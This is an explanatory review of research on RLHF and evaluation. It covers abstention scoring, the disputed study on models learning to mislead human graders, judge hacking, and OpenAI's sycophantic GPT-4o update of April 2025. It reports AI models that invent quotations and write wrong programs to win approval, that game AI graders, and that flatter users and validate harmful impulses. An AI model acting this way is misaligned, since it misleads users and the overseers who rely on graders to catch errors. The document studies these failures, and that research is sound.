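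Tests in 2026 gave mixed results on the second ability. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues stated thresholds to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models still answered almost every question even when the penalties made widespread abstention the better strategy.

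An increase in abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the threshold, either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained 20 per cent of the time on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made them abstain very slightly less. In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Their choices still barely changed with the threshold.

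A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to turn that self-assessment into a realistic probability, and gave the answer only if the probability met the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46 per cent of questions and got 71 per cent of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7 per cent of questions and got 82 per cent of those right, which earned a lower score. But the method depended on suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated it on one dataset and used it on another, it could do worse than never answering.

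Moon's models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which did respond to stated thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' test. In both studies, telling a model the scoring rule didn't by itself make the model follow it well.

### Whether users want a model that abstains

A model that abstains too often is of little use. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. But abstaining reduced errors. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave accurate descriptions 38.8 per cent of the time, but Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30 per cent of questions, while Gemma hallucinated on 59 per cent. The researchers suggest that when a model declines to answer, it should tell the user where to find the information.

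Human grades may also teach a reward model to favour confidence, as in Anthropic's test about American elections. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF amplified overconfident language.

Kalai and colleagues reply that the right threshold depends on the situation, and that a model should be able to guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are serious. They concede that users seldom state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like real use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead withholds the threshold from the products it tests, which search a collection of documents before answering. The researchers deducted 4 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile from 80 per cent confidence. Withholding the threshold lets the test measure how a product behaves for an ordinary customer, although the researchers had to decide on the customer's behalf how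 heavily to penalise an error.

### Whether new scoring has reduced hallucination

Kalai and colleagues showed that a change in scoring can change which method looks best. They had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also improved. The method also raised GPT-5's score, from 0.05 to 0.28, when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models. The experiment compared ways of using finished models and did not train any.

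Training experiments provide more direct evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that also rewards "I don't know". Moderate rewards for this response significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Moon had less success training one small model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow stated thresholds. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The same training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

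The proposal probably doesn't explain the progress in released models, because GPT-5-thinking-mini already abstained on half of the questions in SimpleQA when the 2025 paper appeared. OpenAI had therefore reduced wrong answers while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing, which suggests that such benchmarks discourage abstention but don't prevent it.

Only some evaluations have changed how they score answers. Kalai and colleagues point to a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, used in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues kept the 0-or-1 scale for their main results and cited SWE-bench as a precedent.

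## A disputed experiment: do models learn to persuade graders of wrong answers?

Testers sometimes pass wrong answers, and training on their grades can make those answers more common. To measure this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models by RLHF on two tasks with known answers and paid testers to judge the models' work before and after training. Testers approved the trained models' work more often, but it was hardly more often correct, and they missed more of its errors.

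The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2026, ICLR published a re-examination of it, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They found faults in the original training that they think may explain much of the result.

### The two tasks and the three rewards

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose one and wrote an argument for it. For the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from a collection called APPS.

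The researchers measured correctness, approval and training reward separately. A response was correct if it chose the answer that a panel of readers had settled on without a time limit, or if it was a program that passed every test for its problem (34 tests on average). It was approved if a paid tester, working under a time limit, judged it correct. The training reward was an automatic stand-in for approval.

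They tried three such stand-ins. They trained one reward model for the reading task on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. They trained a more general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models and pick the better one. For programming, the researchers had too few human grades to train a reward model, so they watched how testers worked. Testers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and relied heavily on the results. The researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with testers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different testers' verdicts. The correlation between testers' verdicts and whether the program was actually correct was lower, at 0.49.

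Both models had about 7 billion parameters. The reading model was a version of Llama 2, and the programming model was a version of DeepSeek-Coder. Each had learned to imitate good examples before RLHF began.

The researchers hired 45 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial, they dropped inaccurate participants, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students, dropping some for carelessness or for submitting verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for accurate verdicts, and neither knew whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

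### Higher approval, more missed errors

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Testers' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, the error rate (the share of all responses that testers misjudged) reached 58.5 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate (the share of wrong responses that testers passed as correct) only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the rate might have risen simply because the model was failing on different, harder questions.

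The researchers also checked simpler explanations. A few gullible testers could not have produced the result, because the error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of testers, depending on the setting. Testers did not try less hard, either. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

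Another check was to train the models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose far less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### How the wrong answers got through

The reading model invented evidence even before RLHF, but testers often dismissed the evidence as irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing. One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations full of economic figures in billions of dollars. The tester agreed with the answer and cited those figures.

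The trained model also quoted real lines selectively. It used lines from a science-fiction story to argue that a group of characters were aliens, when the correct answer was robots. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the earlier model, which sometimes revealed the error by starting with a defense of one answer and ending with a defense of the other.

In programming, testers wrote three to five tests for a program, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them all. One wrong program passed four tests and the tester was completely confident in it, although it passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so testers had to rely on running tests. They contained fewer of the errors that testers looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

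### What the reward model could not see

The testers had the passage on the screen, but Chandna and colleagues found in the code that both reward models for the reading task received only the question, the two options and the argument being scored. A table in the appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper lists these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the missing passage.

A reward model in this position has almost no way of telling which answer is right, so it can learn only which arguments sound like those that people approved. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model guesses between two answers and is right half the time. It argues well 30 per cent of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong. The reward model gives 0.7 to good arguments and 0.1 to bad ones. By the exponential formula given earlier for InstructGPT, with an optimisation pressure (β) of 4, training raises the share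 of good arguments to 83 per cent, but the model is still right only half the time. If testers approve answers at the same rates as the reward model's scores, approval and the false positive rate both rise from 28 to 60 per cent. This is close to the pattern that Wen and colleagues reported.

The model in training also lacked information, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified about 86 to 88 per cent as insufficient. A model that can't find the answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. When the researchers reran the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

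The programming task had milder problems, and of the three settings it has held up best to criticism. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that testers found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward also resembled the testers' own checking, which was to run a couple of easy tests.

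### The rerun and its limits

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to the reward model and the model in training. This required a model that could take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, instead of answering first and justifying it afterwards, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

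The researchers had changed several things at once, so they ran another version with the new model and instructions but with the passages again missing or cut. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounts for much of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose, did not return. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed it, and the researchers did not test which. A single run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they were working on an academic budget.

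They also did not repeat the human study. They argue that a model must usually learn to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so a model that hasn't learned the first is unlikely to learn the second. That is reasonable, but they counted a model as exploiting its reward only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. Wen and colleagues' claim would hold even if accuracy rose, as long as approval rose more. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether people find them more convincing than the errors it made before training.

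### Whether the flaws were part of the design

In a reply included in an earlier version of the critique, posted in December 2025, Wen and colleagues wrote that they had meant the reward models to be flawed because they were studying flawed supervision. In their view, withholding the passage imitated a person who has no time to check a long document. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that common training software shortens passages as they had, and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise.

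Chandna and colleagues answer that in the earlier research on which Wen and colleagues modelled their reward, judges had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Without such help, even the most careful judge can't catch a made-up quotation.

The reply is also in tension with the paper. In the paper, Wen and colleagues criticised earlier studies for inducing misleading behaviour by unusual means, and presented their own as a test of a "standard RLHF pipeline". In the reply they call it a "model organism", a term for a model that researchers build with a particular fault in order to study it. A model organism can show that a fault is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

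Both sides accept that training on approval can encourage a model to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues say that user feedback has already caused this in released products, but they object to drawing conclusions about testers' grades. The difference matters because a developer can give testers the source document and more time, and can check their work against known answers, but has no such control over users' clicks. The distinction isn't always sharp, though. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts and vote as they like, so the general reward model used in the rerun learned from something closer to user feedback.

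### Why the worry survives

Even if every criticism of the experiment is right, training on imperfect grades can make errors harder to catch. In an invented example, a model's answers are correct 20 per cent of the time, plausible but wrong 30 per cent and plainly wrong 50 per cent. Testers pass each kind at a different rate, and that rate is its reward. Training with β at 4 changes the mixture as follows.

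| Kind of answer | Testers pass | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 20% | 56% |
| Plausible but wrong | 70% | 30% | 38% |
| Plainly wrong | 10% | 50% | 6% |

By most standards this training is successful, because correct answers have nearly tripled. But testers now pass about 62 per cent of wrong answers, up from about 33 per cent before training. The testers are as careful as they were before. Most wrong answers used to be plainly wrong, and training has removed the errors testers were good at catching, so most of the wrong answers left are plausible and harder to catch.

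More training improves accuracy further, but testers still miss most of the model's errors. With β at 10, the model is right 83 per cent of the time, and testers accept 70 per cent of its wrong answers.

A rising false positive rate doesn't necessarily make the model worse to use. In the example, 59 per cent of the answers that testers approved before training were wrong, compared with 35 per cent afterwards, so somebody who relied only on approved answers would be better off. The testers do become less useful as a check. A developer who watched approval rise from 44 to 78 per cent would see real improvement, but could no longer count on the same testers to find most of the remaining wrong answers.

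The model already made plausible errors before training, and the grades made them more common, so the calculation doesn't depend on any intent to deceive. Shapira and colleagues show that a similar increase can occur without training. If a developer draws many responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward, any fault that is over-represented among high-reward responses becomes more common in what users see.

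This may be relevant to another of Wen and colleagues' results. They tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models. One possible reason is that these models had no plan to mislead anyone, so there was none for the detector to find.

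### When the grader has everything it needs

Chandna and colleagues mainly objected that the reward model lacked the information to reward correctness. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied a case where the grader had enough information. Small models learned to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards from a language model that judged whether each solution was correct. This grader did not have the official answer, but it saw the whole problem and could have checked the arithmetic.

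The models still learned to satisfy the grader more than they learned mathematics. Across 12 pairings of model and grader, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, while the grader accepted more answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded this. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. In a typical accepted error, a fluent solution worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

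For comparison, Wang trained the same models with the official answers as the reward. The larger one improved by 5.4 points, so the AI graders were responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller one showed no clear improvement even with the official answers, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the graders. Better graders also passed fewer wrong answers. By the end of training, the strongest of the main graders passed about half of them, and most of the others passed more than three-quarters.

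These results weaken the idea that the effect depends on missing information. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the grader was a small AI model, so the results may not apply to larger models or human graders.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses earned the top rating. On one of the study's test sets, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

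### New tricks or old errors

A developer could look for dangerous errors before training starts if training only makes existing errors more common, but not if it teaches new ways to mislead. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined which of these happens using programming tests, which can pass wrong programs just as human testers can. One group of models was rewarded for passing each task's original tests, about three on average. Another group trained on the same tasks but had to pass about a hundred different tests for each.

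The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs from one model family that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set. About 48 per cent were wrong, and the rest reflected quirks of the tests. But the share of falsely rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the models were already producing the same wrong outputs before training. On new tasks, models trained with the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the others.

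This is hard to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' account of programming, in which the model seemed to learn to anticipate testers' checks. The experiments differ in ways that could matter. Wen and colleagues used harder problems, a larger model and only the two easiest tests, and relied on people reading the programs for evidence. Zhang trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

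### How many errors experts miss

The invented example assumed that testers pass 70 per cent of plausible errors, which may sound high for experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts missed 56 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct assessments.

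Experts also check some things more thoroughly than others. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten experts who tested AI systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. All ten compared the answers with the papers, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Anthropic's contractors had shown a similar gap four years earlier, when they favoured responses with broken web links. Training a model on such grades would do little to make its citations accurate.

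Graders may reject the strongest models' correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded leading models' answers to physics questions. On three sets of questions from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to faulty questions or faulty grading, and four to the model. On a harder set written by experts, correcting such faults raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47 to 79 per cent. Software did much of the faulty grading, and re-examining failures can't reveal wrong answers that passed. But the study does show that a grader's disagreement with a strong model is no longer good evidence that the model is wrong.

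None of these studies compared the same model before and after RLHF, so they can't say whether training made its errors harder to spot.

### An experiment that would settle it

Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained with a reward model that imitates human judgement poorly can fool people who know more than the reward model did. In the reading task, Chandna and colleagues found that the models' failure to become more accurate depended heavily on how little information they were given. Nobody has yet trained a model with full information and then asked people to judge its errors.

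Researchers could test the critics' explanation by repeating the reading task in four versions, varying whether the reward model and the model in training each see the full passage. They would use the same language model and instructions throughout, and train one more model on true correctness for comparison. Testers who didn't know which model they were judging would then grade wrong answers from before and after training. Some would have three minutes and others half an hour, since a careful reader may need only more time to spot an invented quotation. If the false positive rate still rose when both models saw the full passage and testers had half an hour, Wen and colleagues' warning would apply to well-run training. If it rose only when the passages were missing, the critics would be right about the cause.

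The researchers should also select the highest-reward responses from the untrained model and have testers grade those. If the trained model's errors were more convincing than the errors in those responses, training would have taught the model something new; otherwise, it would only have favoured errors that the model already made.

Such a study would need more questions than the original. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40 to 50 per cent, testers would have to grade nearly 400 wrong answers from each model. A model that is right 72 per cent of the time would have to answer about 1,400 questions to produce that many, and a more accurate model would have to answer more.

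## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against favourable numbers

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025, some of its testers noticed that something was wrong, unlike the testers in the experiment on misleading answers, who missed errors. The company released the update anyway. It made the model more sycophantic, meaning that the model put agreeing with users or flattering them ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

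### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model also had more serious effects than flattery: it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

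By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. This could limit the damage quickly because it needed no new training. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT this way. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't restore an even earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

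### What changed in training

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. These clicks are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not say what that signal measured.

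An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless can add up. A base model endorses a user's false claim 30 per cent of the time. The primary reward is 0.5 lower for endorsing the claim than for correcting it, and each of three changes adds 0.2 to the reward for endorsing it. The table applies the exponential formula given earlier for InstructGPT, with an optimisation pressure (β) of 2.

| Changes included | Reward for endorsing, minus reward for correcting | False claims endorsed after training |
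|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 14% |
| One | −0.3 | 19% |
| Two | −0.1 | 26% |
| Three | +0.1 | 34% |

A developer who tried each change separately would still see training reduce sycophancy from 30 per cent to 19. Training makes the model more sycophantic than it was at the start only when the developer makes all three changes together.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, similarly cites too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up on advice usually doesn't yet know whether it works.

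### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Staff called the best performer HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

The offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, also generally looked good. But none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet made that work part of the review.

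The only warning came from hands-on testing, in which some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify these testers as members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and that it praised users extravagantly.

The sources differ on whether anyone identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI says the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the article mentions the channel before it describes the decision to launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. If the decision-makers knew about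 the channel, though, they had a more specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

OpenAI had to weigh good results from evaluations and a user trial against the subjective impressions of a few experts. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and it has since called this the wrong decision.

### Three separate failures

OpenAI's review included no test for sycophancy, though one was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But a poor score might not have stopped the launch, because OpenAI then treated only its safety evaluations as grounds for blocking a release.

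The A/B test was also biased in favour of sycophancy. One of its measures was how often users clicked thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn those clicks. Users would probably have responded well whether the model had become more useful or merely more flattering, so the result couldn't show which had happened. A larger trial would have given a more precise figure with the same bias. The users who kept the old model were probably talking to the March version, which already flattered people, so even a fair measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse the new model was than that version.

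Finally, OpenAI let favourable numbers outweigh the testers' doubts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious personality fault. If users enjoy flattery, a good A/B result might be 1.5 times as likely for a faulty update as for a sound one. A good result should then raise the company's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10 to 14 per cent. If testers are four times as likely to object to a faulty update, and their judgement is independent of the A/B result, an objection raises the estimate further, to 40 per cent. On these figures, the A/B result gives the company no reason to overrule its testers.

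The decision would look more reasonable if the testers objected to nearly every update. If they were only 1.2 times as likely to object to a faulty update as to a sound one, the estimate would rise to just 17 per cent. OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts how often testers had doubted updates that turned out well.

Testers' tastes can also differ from what users reasonably want. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. A company that always sided with its testers would risk ignoring such complaints.

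### How a mild preference becomes a common behaviour

The mathematics of RLHF explains how users' fairly weak liking for agreement could change a model so much. Besides the condition given in the section on InstructGPT, Shapira and colleagues work out exactly how much training changes the rate of a behaviour:

new rate − base rate = covariance of behaviour and exp(β × reward) / Z

Here behaviour is 1 if a response endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance measures whether behaviour and the exponential weight, exp(β × reward), tend to be high together among the base model's responses. Z, the average weight of those responses, is always positive, so training increases sycophancy exactly when the covariance is positive.

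Suppose that a base model endorses a false claim 30 per cent of the time, endorsing it scores 0.5 higher than correcting it, and β is 2. If correcting scores 0, corrections have a weight of 1 and endorsements a weight of exp(2 × 0.5), or 2.72. The average weight is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.52. With only two kinds of response, the covariance between endorsement and weight is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Dividing 0.36 by 1.52 gives an increase of 0.24, so the model now endorses the claim about 54 per cent of the time.

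Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that people choose the agreeable response 62 per cent of the time. Even this mild preference nearly doubles the rate of sycophancy.

The result also depends on the base model, which is more vulnerable on questions it already answers inconsistently. If it endorsed the claim only 1 per cent of the time, the same reward would raise the rate to less than 3 per cent.

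People who dislike blatant flattery can still teach a model to flatter. Suppose nine-tenths of the model's endorsements are mild, and 55 per cent of testers prefer a mild endorsement to a correction. The other tenth are so fawning that 95 per cent of testers prefer the correction. The average reward for endorsing is then 0.11 lower than for correcting. Very weak training pressure (β = 0.1) reduces the overall rate of endorsement from 30 to 29.8 per cent. With stronger pressure (β = 2), the rate rises to 37 per cent, because mild endorsements increase by more than fawning ones decrease, even though training almost eliminates the fawning ones.

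### When users grade answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons people might prefer agreement to accuracy. An agreeable response can seem kinder, even to a tester who doesn't share the user's belief. A tester may also share the user's false belief and mistake the agreeable response for the correct one.

The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the response. A user who asks about a myth they believe and is told it is true has little reason to click thumbs-down, whereas a hired tester reading the same exchange may know it is false. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' grades of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on independent testers' grades. They have not tested this, but the thumbs data in the April update did come from users grading their own conversations.

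### What public reward models favour

The same researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement with a mistaken user. They used factual questions and wrote prompts in which the user either suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure or challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

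The reward models gave truthful responses the higher average score on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40 per cent they scored the endorsements higher, which created the wrong incentive.

Shapira and colleagues then drew several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As they drew more responses, the chosen ones became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. These results support the theory, but they give no information about the rewards that OpenAI used.

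### Removing the reward for agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy is

(1/β) × log(average weight of endorsements / average weight of corrections)

or zero if that figure is negative. In the example where the rate rose to 54 per cent, the penalty is ½ × log(2.72), or 0.5. This cancels the extra reward for agreement and keeps the rate at 30 per cent. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of ordinary training least.

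The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy already in the base model. It also requires a reliable way to detect when a response endorses a false claim, which is difficult if the response never explicitly agrees but mentions only the facts that suit the user. A model trained with a faulty detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing among finished responses.

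In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use a reward that needs neither human grades nor known answers. They give a model a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion and sample a group of responses. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many others in the group will answer "true". An answer scores higher if it is more common than predicted. If the predicted share of "true" answers is 50 per cent and the actual share is 60 per cent, "true" scores log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and "false" scores log(0.4/0.5), or −0.22. Responses also score higher for accurate predictions.

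After this training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent before. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Two methods that use known answers performed about as well and needed much less computation. The new reward encourages the model to report what it believes, so the reward can't correct mistaken beliefs. True-or-false questions also differ greatly from requests for advice, such as the one about a café that GPT-4o handled badly.

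### Warmth and accuracy

A model can become more sycophantic even when nobody grades its responses. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites, then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

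The warm models made more errors on all four subjects. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase in the results was 7.4 points for plain questions, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

The researchers also ran standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Scores were much the same as before, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those two tests would have missed most of the damage. Two of the tests that did reveal it, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, are also widely used, so the choice of test mattered. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *International AI Safety Report* that a failure to find risks through red teaming doesn't mean the risks are low.

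To check whether any retraining would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The change in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. This suggests that warmth caused the errors, although the two sets of responses may have differed in other ways.

OpenAI had also been trying to improve ChatGPT's personality in April 2025, so the study by Ibrahim and colleagues offers one possible reason why OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning with user feedback, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models by imitation. They acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated methods, and that messages combining emotion, personal details and a factual question may be rare in practice.

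A warm style may not have to make a model less reliable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) examines whether the way researchers build the training conversations causes the problem. It reports that ordinary warmth training also makes models easier to trick into producing harmful output. As an alternative, Cheung and Yang wrote conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the assistant responds warmly while calming things down, so that being warm doesn't require giving the user what they want.

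### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's main promise was to let faults in a model's behaviour block a launch. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its review, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase to let interested users try a model before launch and give direct feedback.

The A/B test in April 2025 had measured only whether users liked the model, but by August OpenAI was measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant progress in reducing sycophancy, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the figures. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

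*GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the reduction a large improvement but warns that penalising obvious sycophancy may eventually produce a kind that users don't notice. For example, training against fawning endorsements could improve a test score that depended on them while mild endorsements became more common.

OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer after users found it too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's developer forum, quotes the announcement, which called the changes subtle and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. OpenAI had tested for the problem and announced a small update, as it had promised. The user who wrote the post still complained that "Great question!" was appearing in responses where it hadn't before.

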